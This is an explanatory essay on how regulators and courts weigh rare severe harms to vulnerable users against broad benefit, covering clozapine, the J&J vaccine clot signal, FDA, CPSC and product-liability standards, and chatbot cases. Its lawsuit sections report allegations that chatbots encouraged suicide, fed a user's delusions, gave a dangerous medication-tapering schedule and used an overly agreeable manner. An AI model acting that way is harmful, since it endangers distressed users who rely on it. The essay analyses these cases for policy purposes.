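# Deciding when rare severe harms to vulnerable users should block a broadly beneficial product, from drugs and devices to chatbots

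## The decision and the terms it needs

A benefit-risk assessment is a structured judgement of whether a product's benefits outweigh its harms for its intended users. Medicines regulators make such judgements routinely, and any company that puts a new product on sale makes one less formally. The judgement is hard when a product helps most of its users but severely harms a few. Severe harm means death, lasting injury, or a serious medical or psychiatric emergency. Those harmed are often vulnerable users, people whose age, illness, crisis or circumstances make them more likely than most to suffer such harm.

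Clozapine is a drug of this kind. Pharmacy Times (2025) describes it as the only drug approved in the US for schizophrenia that resists other treatment. It can also cause severe neutropenia, a shortage of certain white blood cells, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns can lead to fatal infections.

ChatGPT is the obvious case among chatbots. OpenAI offers it to the public for almost any use, including learning new skills and finding one's way through a healthcare system, which the company mentions in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A mother whose daughter confided in ChatGPT on the night of her suicide is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot's design led to the death, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

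The evidence of harm is stronger for clozapine, which is known to cause neutropenia, than for ChatGPT. Courts have yet to decide whether ChatGPT caused any death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes a group of lawsuits in San Francisco whose plaintiffs say that it drove people to self-harm and, in some cases, suicide. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement because, it says, first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That may be true, but a company or regulator still has to decide what to do with the product in the meantime, and leaving it unchanged is also a decision.

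### The possible decisions

In rough order of severity, the decision-maker can choose among these:

1. **Open release.** Anyone can have the product as it stands.
2. **Redesign.** The maker changes the product so that the hazard shrinks or disappears, and everyone gets the changed version.
3. **Warning.** The product stays as it is, and users or their doctors learn of the danger. For a US prescription drug the strongest form is the boxed warning on the label.
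4. **Restricted access.** Only people who meet set safety conditions can have the product, or only intermediaries who meet them can supply it.
5. **Age limit.** Nobody below a certain age may use the product, or some part of it.
6. **Blocking or withdrawal.** Nobody may have it. Blocking comes before release and withdrawal after.

The order only roughly reflects how much each decision takes away from users. A redesign that removes a useful feature can take more from an adult than a warning would. An age limit requires little of an adult beyond proof of age, but it excludes every child, including those the product would have helped.

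Clozapine has moved along this scale. From 2015 the FDA required a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a risk management plan that goes beyond the label. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients had to enrol, and pharmacies could not dispense the drug until the prescriber had reported a blood count. In November 2024 an advisory committee voted 14 to 1 to eliminate key parts of the programme. Prescribers and patient groups had told the committee that the paperwork sometimes caused life-threatening interruptions in treatment for the patients the programme was meant to protect, as Psychiatric News (2025) reported. The FDA removed the programme in June 2025, having decided that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks without it. The danger remains, and according to the FDA's *Information on Clozapine*, the boxed warnings stay and the agency still recommends regular blood tests.

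So the choice is rarely just between blocking a product and releasing it. Clozapine was on sale throughout, and the argument was over the conditions. A decision-maker can also combine measures, or apply them to only one feature or group of users. In September 2025 OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT that send parents safety notifications about a teenager's use. In February 2026 it was preparing a "trusted contact" feature that would let adults name someone to notify when they may need support. Both redesigns keep the chatbot available to the people they are meant to protect, though whether they work is a question of evidence.

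### Three US regimes

With rare exceptions, a company cannot market a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. The company must show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, meaning the purpose for which the company offers it. The company develops and tests the drug, and FDA experts review its laboratory, animal and human studies to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. The FDA accepts more risk where the potential benefit is great, above all in treatments for life-threatening conditions, which is why a drug as dangerous as clozapine can be sold. The agency can still change the label or the conditions of supply years after approval.

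The FDA also regulates medical devices, but how closely it reviews them before sale depends on their class. Class I covers low-risk items such as elastic bandages and tongue depressors, most of which need no advance review. Most Class II devices, such as dialysis equipment, need 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. This is a lighter requirement than proof from scratch. Class III devices, such as mechanical heart valves, generally need full premarket approval with clinical data. After sale, any death or serious injury that a device may have caused or contributed to must be reported to the FDA, according to its *Overview of Device Regulation*.

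The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) acts mainly after products are sold and gives no premarket approvals. Congress created it in 1972 to protect the public from "unreasonable risks of injury", and it covers some 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers, though not drugs or medical devices. It looks for hazards in emergency-room injury reports and death certificates. When it finds one, it usually negotiates a recall with the company, because it can generally order one only after a hearing. Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018) counts only about 40 mandatory safety rules and bans under the commission's founding act since 1972. In most cases the commission must defer to voluntary standards that industry largely writes. Children's products are the main exception to this after-sale approach. Their makers must certify that they comply with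 the safety rules, generally based on tests by an outside laboratory, according to CPSC's *Online Sellers Safety Guide FAQs*. The category covers only products primarily for children 12 or younger, so a product for all ages counts as "general use", however many children use it.

Accounts differ on how much the CPSC can do now. It regained a quorum on 8 September 2026, and its acting chairman speaks of "unprecedented enforcement results" in CPSC's *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). Former staff members fear that more than a year of cuts has left it weaker than ever, according to Consumer Reports' *The Tiny Government Agency That Protects Americans From Dangerous Products Is Broken*.

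A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit easily into any of these regimes. US law decides whether a product is a medical device largely by its intended use, and OpenAI offers ChatGPT for nearly everything. Much of the legal pressure therefore comes through the courts, after the alleged harm. Eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Two days later, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

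### Measuring the risk

All three regimes, and the courts, need some way of saying how large a risk is. Suppose that 10 people in every million suffer a certain severe harm each year without ever touching the product. That is the background rate. Suppose that among users the figure is 15 in a million. (Both numbers are invented.)

The absolute risk for a user is 15 in a million per year. The relative risk is the users' rate divided by the background rate, 15/10 = 1.5, which a newspaper would report as a 50 per cent increase. The attributable risk is the difference between the two rates, 15 − 10 = 5 in a million per year, if the product causes that difference.

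"Up 50 per cent" and "five more in a million" describe the same increase but leave very different impressions. For a decision about release, the absolute difference usually matters more because it shows how many more people would be hurt. Relative risk can mislead in either direction. Tripling a one-in-a-billion risk hardly matters, while a 5 per cent rise in a common cause of death would kill many people.

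The example also shows why a count of cases is not enough to judge a product. Fifteen of the million users came to harm, but 10 would have come to harm anyway, and the counts don't show which 10. The difference of five is also a net figure, so the product could have harmed five people, or harmed eight and saved three.

The proviso about cause also matters. If people already in distress are more likely to turn to a chatbot, its users will have a higher suicide rate than the general public even if the chatbot does no harm. The right background rate is the one the same users would have had without the chatbot, which nobody can observe directly.

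Averages can also hide risks concentrated in a small group. Suppose that all five extra cases fall among 10,000 vulnerable users, and that the other 990,000 face no added risk. The added risk for the vulnerable group is then one in 2,000 each year, a hundred times the average. A regulator might approve the product based on the average but reject it based on the risk to the vulnerable group.

### Kinds of vulnerability

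To protect those 10,000 people without taking the product from everyone else, someone has to identify them. Some kinds of vulnerability are easier to identify than others.

How visible a vulnerability is depends largely on who is looking. A shop assistant can see that a customer is a child, but a website needs age assurance to find out. Nobody, including the patient, can see a clozapine patient's white-cell count falling, but a blood test can detect it. Strangers don't know that someone has epilepsy until the person mentions it. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A request for such a schedule would itself reveal the vulnerability to any system designed to detect it.

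Vulnerability can also be permanent or temporary. Epilepsy may last a lifetime, childhood ends on a known date, and a suicidal crisis can begin and end within days. A check at sign-up can identify children and people with epilepsy, but it will miss an adult who is well at sign-up and in crisis three months later. Only a safeguard that operates throughout the period of use has a chance of identifying that person.

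A warning works only for users who recognise that it applies to them. Someone with a peanut allergy knows to read the packet, but a person in the middle of a delusion may know their diagnosis and still not see that it applies at that moment. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that he shared intense delusions with the chatbot and that it drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. If his account is right, a warning at the top of the screen would probably not have helped him much.

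### What makes chatbots unusual

The FDA weighs a drug's benefits and risks for a particular use, but ChatGPT has many uses, and what people do with it changes over time. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports OpenAI's own finding that people on individual ChatGPT plans had tried roughly twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as in their first month. Someone who first uses it for help with a spreadsheet may later ask about medication. There is therefore no single benefit to weigh against the harm, and banning the product would remove the spreadsheet help along with the medical advice.

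A chatbot also reaches users without a prescriber. A clozapine patient has a doctor who knows the diagnosis and a pharmacist who fills the prescription, but anyone can open ChatGPT, and advertising pays for free access. The parents in the epilepsy case allege that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence. However the court rules on that claim, no professional had to approve the schedule before their daughter could see it.

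Chatbots also keep changing, so a study may describe a version that the maker has since replaced. A clinical trial of clozapine, by contrast, describes the same molecule that a pharmacy will dispense ten years later. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) lists more than 20 major announcements from one event. The maker of a children's toy must retest it after any material change, and a similar rule for chatbots would require almost continuous testing.

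The total harm also depends on how many people use the product. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. By 29 September it was reporting a "collective" 1.2 billion, which may include users of its other products. At the invented rate of five extra cases per million users per year, 1.2 billion users would mean 6,000 people severely harmed every year by a product that is harmless to nearly everyone. The product's benefits also grow with the number of users, as do the drawbacks of any restriction.

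A chatbot's maker has an advantage over a drug company because it can look for signs of distress as people use its product. Every message to ChatGPT passes through OpenAI's systems, and the company says it is improving how its models detect these signs, partly by testing them on long simulated conversations about mental health. It can also change the product for all its users at once, without a recall. That makes redesign a more powerful option than it is for most drugs, though it depends on the company or its software reading what people write when they are in severe distress.

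## Choosing the standard the product must meet

Whether a product should be on sale depends on its benefits and harms, the standard it must meet, and who has to prove that it meets that standard. A drug company must provide this proof before the first sale, while for most consumer goods the regulator must prove that the product falls short, often years after sales begin. Where evidence is scarce, as it is for chatbots, the burden of proof alone can decide the outcome.

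### Drugs

Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, a company can't sell a new drug without approval, which requires "substantial evidence" that the drug works. Congress defined this evidence, in language an appeals court quoted in *Pfizer Inc. v. Richardson*, as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect under the conditions on the label. In practice this means clinical trials that compare patients on the drug with similar patients who aren't taking it.

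The FDA used to expect two pivotal trials before approving a drug. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who directed its biologics centre, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) reports that former FDA officials had concerns about how the agency developed and announced the policy. The agency has since put the change into draft guidance, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes as making the old exception the norm. One trial will usually involve fewer patients than two, so a rare harm is less likely to appear before approval.

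The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) defines a "safe" drug as one whose benefits outweigh its risks, because every drug can have adverse effects. Reviewers set out their judgement in a table with rows for the disease, the existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and how to manage them. In each row they record the evidence and its uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. The method is qualitative and has no formula for weighing deaths against symptom relief, so reviewers have to justify that judgement in words.

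The FDA judges a drug for the intended population as a whole, which can put the agency at odds with individual patients. It will refuse a drug that would do more harm than good overall if nobody can predict who would benefit, even when some patients would accept the risk. If doctors can identify the patients who would benefit, the agency can approve the drug for them alone.

The invented product from earlier adds risk for only 10,000 of its million users. If it were a drug and doctors could identify those users, the FDA could approve it for everyone else and use the label to warn those 10,000 against taking it. Otherwise, the agency would have to weigh the benefits and risks across all million users, and a large benefit to the other 990,000 might lead it to approve the drug.

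The FDA accepts less risk when patients already have safer treatments, and even less for preventive medicines, whose users may be healthy. For opioids and other controlled substances, it also considers misuse and accidental exposure among people outside the intended group. This approach is relevant to any product that easily reaches people it wasn't designed for.

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug because evidence is missing. Under the drug rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), having too little information to determine whether a drug is safe is a ground for refusal. Since 1962 the law has also directed the agency to refuse approval, and to withdraw any earlier approval, if a drug lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, as the Supreme Court explained in a 1973 opinion (reproduced by FindLaw). The agency may accept smaller trials for serious rare diseases, but it still requires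 proof that the drug works. The drawback is that patients have to wait for a drug that may turn out to be good while the company gathers evidence.

### Medical devices

The device statute directs the FDA to weigh "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". The detailed rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), requires the benefits to outweigh the risks when people use the device for its intended purpose, with adequate directions and warnings against unsafe use. The evidence must also show that the device poses no unreasonable risk. To count as effective, the device must give clinically significant results in "a significant portion of the target population", which need not mean most of it.

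The FDA can consider a wider range of evidence for devices than for drugs. Besides controlled trials, it may rely on partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories from qualified experts, and substantial experience with a device already on sale. Proof of effectiveness should still come mainly from well-controlled studies, unless the agency decides that other valid evidence is enough.

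Isolated case reports and unsupported opinions can't prove that a device is safe or unsafe, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is in doubt. It seems right to treat individual reports of deaths after chatbot use the same way, as a reason to investigate but not as proof that the chatbot is unsafe.

The manufacturer must make sure that adequate evidence exists and supply it to the FDA. If it doesn't, the agency may put the device in Class III, which gets the strictest review. A well-controlled study must use a test device with a standardised design and performance, which would be awkward for a chatbot company because its product may change several times before a long trial ends.

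### Consumer products

In 2022, Congress banned inclined sleepers for infants in a few lines of the U.S. Code, titled *Banning of inclined sleepers for infants*, and enacted a similar ban on padded crib bumpers. The CPSC generally has to follow a much longer procedure to ban a product by its own rule.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must publish an analysis of the rule's costs and benefits, including any it can't express in money, and identify who would receive the benefits and bear the costs. It has to consider how much the public needs the product and how the rule would affect its usefulness, price and availability. It must then find that the rule is reasonably necessary to reduce an unreasonable risk of injury, that the expected benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs, and that the rule is the least burdensome requirement that would adequately reduce the risk.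 If companies have adopted a voluntary standard, the CPSC must also find that the standard probably won't work or that too few companies will follow it.

To ban a product, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must also find that no feasible safety standard would adequately protect the public. Congress thus made redesign the normal remedy and a ban the last resort. Courts can review the CPSC's findings and have struck down rules because the findings were inadequate. If the CPSC can't estimate how many injuries a rule would prevent, it will struggle to justify the rule, and the product will stay on sale.

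Whether a risk is unreasonable is a matter of judgement. The CPSC's reporting rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), list the product's usefulness, the number of people exposed, the severity and likelihood of injury, the available alternatives and the feasibility of removing the hazard. Under these rules, a knife's sharp blade isn't a defect, because a blunt knife would be useless. But a kite made of electrically conductive material is defective because it could electrocute someone if it touched a power line, even though the material adds to its beauty.

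Chatbots have features that could fall on either side of that line. Their agreeable, humanlike manner is part of what attracts people, and many plaintiffs allege that it is also part of the danger. If a chatbot would work nearly as well if it were less agreeable, that trait is more like the kite's material than the knife's edge. Candid advice about medication may be closer to the knife's edge if it is both useful and dangerous.

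When the CPSC considers how likely an injury is, it looks at foreseeable misuse and at who is exposed to the product, such as children, the elderly or people with disabilities. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Policy on establishing priorities for Commission action*, it also tends to give dangers to these groups higher priority, other things being equal, because their members are often less able to judge or escape them. A hazard to children is therefore more likely to get the Commission's attention, but the Commission still has to make all the findings.

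The company must also report to the CPSC as soon as it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The information can come from complaints, lawsuits or scientific studies, and the company should not wait for someone to get hurt. The CPSC urges companies to report even when they are unsure whether a product is defective. Part of the reason is Congress's finding in the *Consumer Product Safety Act* that consumers often can't anticipate the risks of complex products or protect themselves adequately.

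The act probably does not apply to chatbots, because it covers an "article" for consumers' use, and its drafters in 1972 were thinking of physical objects. A chatbot company could still adopt the reporting duty voluntarily, at far less cost than a drug trial.

### Product liability

Courts apply a fourth standard after someone has been hurt. Under the risk-utility test common in US states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The injured person usually has to prove that the design was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

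The law is more favorable to plaintiffs in California, where many of the chatbot suits are pending. Under the state supreme court's decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once a plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The plaintiff can therefore still lose for lack of evidence about causation, but a lack of evidence about benefits counts against the manufacturer. A plaintiff can also win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

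A company must warn people about rare reactions even if its product is well designed. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man caught polio from a vaccine he received at a mass immunisation clinic. The risk was around one in a million, but a federal appeals court held that the manufacturer still had a duty to make sure recipients knew about it. A drug company can normally meet this duty by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. At the clinic, no doctor was weighing the risk for each person, so the warning had to reach the public directly. Chatbot users are in much the same position. The worse a harm is, the rarer it can be and still need a warning, so a risk of death calls for a warning at a much lower frequency than a risk of a rash.

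These rules were developed around physical goods, and software companies have often argued that they don't sell "products" in this sense. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed design-defect claims to proceed against Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters. The ruling came early in the case, and other courts need not follow it.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly includes software and AI systems, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It also covers medically recognised damage to mental health. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume a defect unless the company can rebut it. A similar presumption can help claimants who show that a defect or causal link is likely but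 face excessive difficulty proving it because the technology is so complex.

Courts must also consider the specific needs of the group the company intends the product for. That group is obvious for a children's toy, but it could be nearly everyone for a general-purpose chatbot.

### Intended use and the chatbot

The device standard looks like the most natural of these for a chatbot that gives medical or psychological advice, but it applies mainly to products that their makers intend to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which draws on health records that users upload. On its website, OpenAI describes the service as support for medical care and as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*.

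European device law works in a similar way. *Reaching the last mile* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wooden stick, which is a food accessory inside an ice lolly but a medical device when its maker sells it for throat examinations. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the European rules because they have no stated medical purpose. The paper also analyses designs for a chatbot for stroke survivors and finds that apparently small choices could change its legal status. A chatbot that gives general information about strokes is probably exempt, but one that tailors its answers to a particular patient may not be.

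In principle, then, a company can't escape regulation with a disclaimer alone, but many have gone without approval. Marsfeldt and colleagues cite a survey of 1,055 customised health chatbots, none of which had approval from European, American or Australian device regulators as of September 2024. Some 59 per cent presented themselves as medical experts, using titles such as "Doctor" or "Therapist" in their names or descriptions.

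### What the FDA's advisers said

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, to consider some hypothetical products. The first was a prescription chatbot that would imitate a human therapist for adults with major depressive disorder who were not seeing a therapist. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported that some members thought it could help people who were waiting for a clinician or had none nearby. Others worried that it might give wrong advice or miss emotional cues, and several wanted a clinician to oversee the treatment.

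The psychiatrist John Torous said regulators should "assume the worst-case scenario" and leave it to makers to show that each chatbot can minimise the risks. He also asked what a study should compare the chatbot with, since its benefit might look very different compared with a drug than with a walk or an ordinary chat with a computer.

The members were more doubtful about over-the-counter sale. Wayne Goodman, also a psychiatrist, said the idea made him very nervous and would have limited the product to mild depression. Ray Dorsey wanted years of safety data on thousands of people, because hundreds of thousands would use the product. The proposal to extend the chatbot to children and adolescents left the panel almost speechless. Chevon Rariy said there were no data on this use in children and asked for a very high standard.

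Orrick's *FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee Considers Generative AI Therapy Chatbots for Depression* (2025) reports that the committee also recommended testing a therapy chatbot under clinical supervision before giving it more autonomy. The committee said trials should count suicidal thoughts and self-injury as safety events, measure how often the system misses them, and exclude as few people as possible. Broad enrollment is especially important for rare harms, because a trial that leaves out suicidal patients can't show what happens when one of them uses the chatbot anyway.

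All of this advice was about hypothetical products. At the time, the FDA had not cleared any mental health device that used generative AI. In January 2026 it revised its policy on general wellness products, under which it leaves low-risk products alone if they promote a healthy lifestyle without claiming to treat a disease. In May the Petrie-Flom Center still described health chatbots as unregulated by the agency.

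The panel hesitated to let a purpose-built therapy chatbot treat depressed adults without supervision, even after FDA review. Oddly, a depressed adult or a 15-year-old can have much the same conversation with a general-purpose chatbot that has had no review.

### Should health chatbots count as devices?

The Petrie-Flom Center's article, by two Harvard-affiliated students, argues that medical device rules already apply to ChatGPT Health. The FDA can determine a product's intended use from its design, its distribution and what the company knows about how customers use it, as well as from advertising. The article argues that if people predictably ask ChatGPT Health for diagnoses and OpenAI doesn't stop it from giving them, diagnosis is one of its intended uses. It adds that personalised answers look more trustworthy than a web page, and that someone who can't afford a doctor has a financial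 reason to believe a false all-clear.

Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* applies similar reasoning to therapy. Its researchers found that chatbots regularly function as mental health tools whatever their developers call them, and that users come to depend on them very differently from how they used earlier digital health devices. If the risk comes from how people use a product, it makes little sense to use its label to decide whether to check it.

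But an argument from actual use could cover too many products. People also put their symptoms into search engines, and few would want the FDA to approve a search engine before anyone could use it. Device status might also lead companies to block health questions altogether, which would most hurt people without a doctor, whom the rule is partly meant to protect. The device test is also designed for products with a defined purpose, a target population and a stable design, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks.

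Regulating by function would answer some of these objections. The FDA can treat one function of a product as a device without treating every other function as one. Under this approach, the case for regulating ChatGPT Health is fairly strong, since OpenAI offers it specifically for health and it uses a person's own records, but the case for regulating all of ChatGPT because some users ask about a cough is weak. Emotional support is the hardest function to classify, because it can begin in the middle of a conversation about homework.

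### The lawsuits

Courts are dealing with these questions case by case. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thinking, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They claim that the design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that Adam misused the product in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

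The verdict, if there is one, will depend largely on whether a safer design was available and would have made a difference. OpenAI's defence of misuse is weaker if the company could foresee that distressed teenagers would use ChatGPT in this way. Either side could cite the number of referrals, OpenAI as evidence that its safeguards worked as intended, and the plaintiffs as evidence that the system detected the danger but continued the conversation.

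The attorneys general of eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia), who sued on 14 October 2026, instead mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the complaints cite encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that OpenAI claimed for its app. The states also allege that the company collected children's data without proper consent. Florida had sued over similar concerns in June.

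A case about misleading claims doesn't depend on weighing the product's benefits against its harms. OpenAI could have exaggerated ChatGPT's safety even if the product does more good than harm. A victory for the states might therefore change what OpenAI tells parents without establishing how safe ChatGPT has to be.

The lawsuit against Google over Gemini, its AI model, concerns a child who didn't choose the product. Parents in North Carolina allege that their 13-year-old daughter discussed suicide with Google's AI for months on a school laptop. They say she exchanged thousands of messages, many through AI Mode in Google Search, before the school told them. Their complaint accuses Google of marketing the laptops as safe while adding AI without fair warning to parents and administrators. Love (2026) reports in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* that Google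 didn't immediately respond to a request for comment.

In the week of that report, Google switched off AI tools, including Google Search, by default for school pupils' accounts. Schools that turn Search back on must accept the AI features with it, which Josh Golin of the children's advocacy group Fairplay called an attempt to "strong-arm schools". Google's change suggests that a more restrictive default was feasible, which matters under both the risk-utility test and the CPSC's idea of unreasonable risk, but it doesn't prove the family's allegations.

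The four standards would place quite different demands on a chatbot, and on anyone who wanted to restrict it.

| Standard | Who must prove what | If evidence is missing | Applied to a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Before sale, the company proves that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients | The FDA refuses approval | The company would run controlled trials for each health claim and identify users for whom the risk is too high |
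| Devices needing premarket approval | Before sale, the company gives reasonable assurance that probable benefits outweigh probable risks | The device stays off the market | The company would test a fixed version on its intended users, including those at risk of suicide |
| Consumer products | Usually after sale, the CPSC shows that the risk is unreasonable and that its rule is the least burdensome that would work | The product usually stays on sale | The CPSC would have to show that a dangerous feature isn't worth its risk, and the company would report serious hazards early |
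| Product liability | After an injury, the claimant proves a defect and causation, though in California the company may then have to justify its design | The claim usually fails, unless a presumption or a shifted burden helps the claimant | The claimant would point to a safer design or a missing warning that would have prevented the harm |

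## Estimating how often the severe harm occurs and what causes it

Whichever standard applies, someone has to estimate how many people the product severely harms. The work usually begins with a few alarming reports, and it takes five steps to turn them into an estimate:

1. Define the event precisely enough that two doctors reading the same file would usually agree on whether it happened.
2. Count the people who used the product, and for how long.
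3. Find the background rate and use it to calculate the expected number of events.
4. Test whether the product caused any excess.
5. Report a range, along with the assumptions behind it.

### When a trial finds no harm

Even if a company tests a product on 3,000 people and none of them is severely harmed, the true risk could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if no events occur among n users, the 95 per cent upper bound on the risk is about 3/n, which is 1 in 1,000 in this example.

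The rule assumes that each of n users independently has the same risk p of harm, so the chance that none is harmed is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, since a higher risk would very probably have produced at least one case. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

For 3,000 people the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the trial can't rule out a risk of 1 in 2,000. At that risk the company would expect 1.5 cases in the trial, but would see none about 22 per cent of the time. It would need about 6,000 people without a case to rule the risk out.

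The trial participants would also have to be from the vulnerable group. The invented product described earlier adds a risk of 1 in 2,000 only for the vulnerable 1 per cent of its users. A trial of 3,000 typical users would include about 30 of these people. If none of the 30 suffered the harm, the company could rule out only a risk above roughly 1 in 10 for that group.

Vaccine trials before licensing can also include only a limited number of people, so regulators have to look for rare side effects afterwards (Gürtler, Seitz and Schramm, 2021, *Cerebral venous thrombosis after COVID-19 vaccination*).

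### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

The United States authorised Johnson & Johnson's single-dose Covid-19 vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use. Schuchat and Marks (2021) said in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* that the agencies were reviewing six cases of a rare clot in the veins that drain the brain, all in women aged 18 to 48. The women also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form, which is unusual in someone with a clot.

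Clinics had given 6.86 million doses by then, so the rate was 0.87 cases per million doses. The CDC's Shimabukuro (2021), in *Reports of cerebral venous sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia after Janssen COVID-19 vaccine*, compared the six cases with the number expected if the vaccine had no effect.

The comparison covered women aged 20 to 50, who had received 1,402,712 doses. Estimates of the background rate for this type of clot, with or without low platelets, ran from 0.5 to 2 cases per 100,000 people a year. Shimabukuro took the time at risk as half of 41 days, or 5.6 per cent of a year. The lowest background rate then gives

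1,402,712 × 0.5/100,000 × 0.056 ≈ 0.39 expected cases,

and the highest gives 1.58. Six cases was therefore between 3.8 and 15.2 times the expected number. Even at the highest background rate, chance alone would produce six or more cases less than 1 per cent of the time.

The age range matches the six patients so closely, though, that it may have been chosen to fit them, which would exaggerate the ratio. Across all 6.86 million doses, the same method gives 1.9 to 7.7 expected cases, which would make six unremarkable.

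Defining the event more narrowly deals with this problem. *Incidence of sinus thrombosis with thrombocytopenia*, a study of Finland's whole population, found that the clot and low platelets occurred together in only 0.18 people per million in 28 days. At that rate, about 0.9 cases would be expected among all the American recipients. The actual number was higher, so there was an excess even without analyzing younger women separately.

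The AstraZeneca vaccine showed how defining a harm too broadly can hide a signal. Among 34 million recipients in Europe, there were 222 reported clots in the veins of the brain or abdomen, which might have been within the background range, according to *Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia after COVID-19 Vaccination*. The low platelet counts alongside the clots stood out.

Several other facts pointed to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine as the cause. The same reporting system had received no reports of this clot after 97.9 million doses of Pfizer's vaccine, and three after 84.7 million doses of Moderna's, all in patients with normal platelets. The six patients' symptoms began 6 to 13 days after the injection. Doctors tested five of them for antibodies linked to a rare reaction to the blood thinner heparin, and all five were positive.

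A separate monitoring system had found no cases among about 113,000 recipients. By the rule of three, that result was compatible with a risk of up to 27 per million, several times the rate the CDC eventually reported.

In *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, MacNeil, Su and colleagues (2021) reported 15 confirmed cases in about 7.98 million doses by 21 April. Oliver, Wallace and colleagues (2022), in *Use of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*, later counted 54 cases, eight of them fatal, among people vaccinated by the end of August, and concluded that the evidence supported a causal link. These counts include clots outside the brain.

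| Group | Cases per million doses, April count | Cases per million doses, August count |
|---|---|---|
| Women 18–49 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Women 50 and over | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Men 18–49 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Men 50 and over | 0 | 1.5 |

Women under 50 had the highest risk in both counts, but the gap between them and everyone else was smaller than it appeared in April. The early rate for older women was based on two cases, and it roughly quadrupled in the later count. Men had no cases in April and 17 later, so the absence of early cases did not mean the vaccine was safe for men.

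The benefits also varied with age. MacNeil and colleagues reported that a million doses given to women under 50 would prevent about six Covid deaths over the following month and cause about seven clotting cases. Among women 50 and over, the same number would prevent 394 deaths and cause one case. On 23 April the advisory committee voted 10 to 4 to resume vaccination for all adults, with a warning. By December other vaccines were plentiful, and the committee voted unanimously to prefer them, although it still judged this one better than no vaccine.

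### OpenAI's estimates of distress

Chatbots had no comparable reporting system in October 2025, as far as contributors to Psychiatric Times (2025) knew. That month, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07 per cent show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some users in more than one of these groups.

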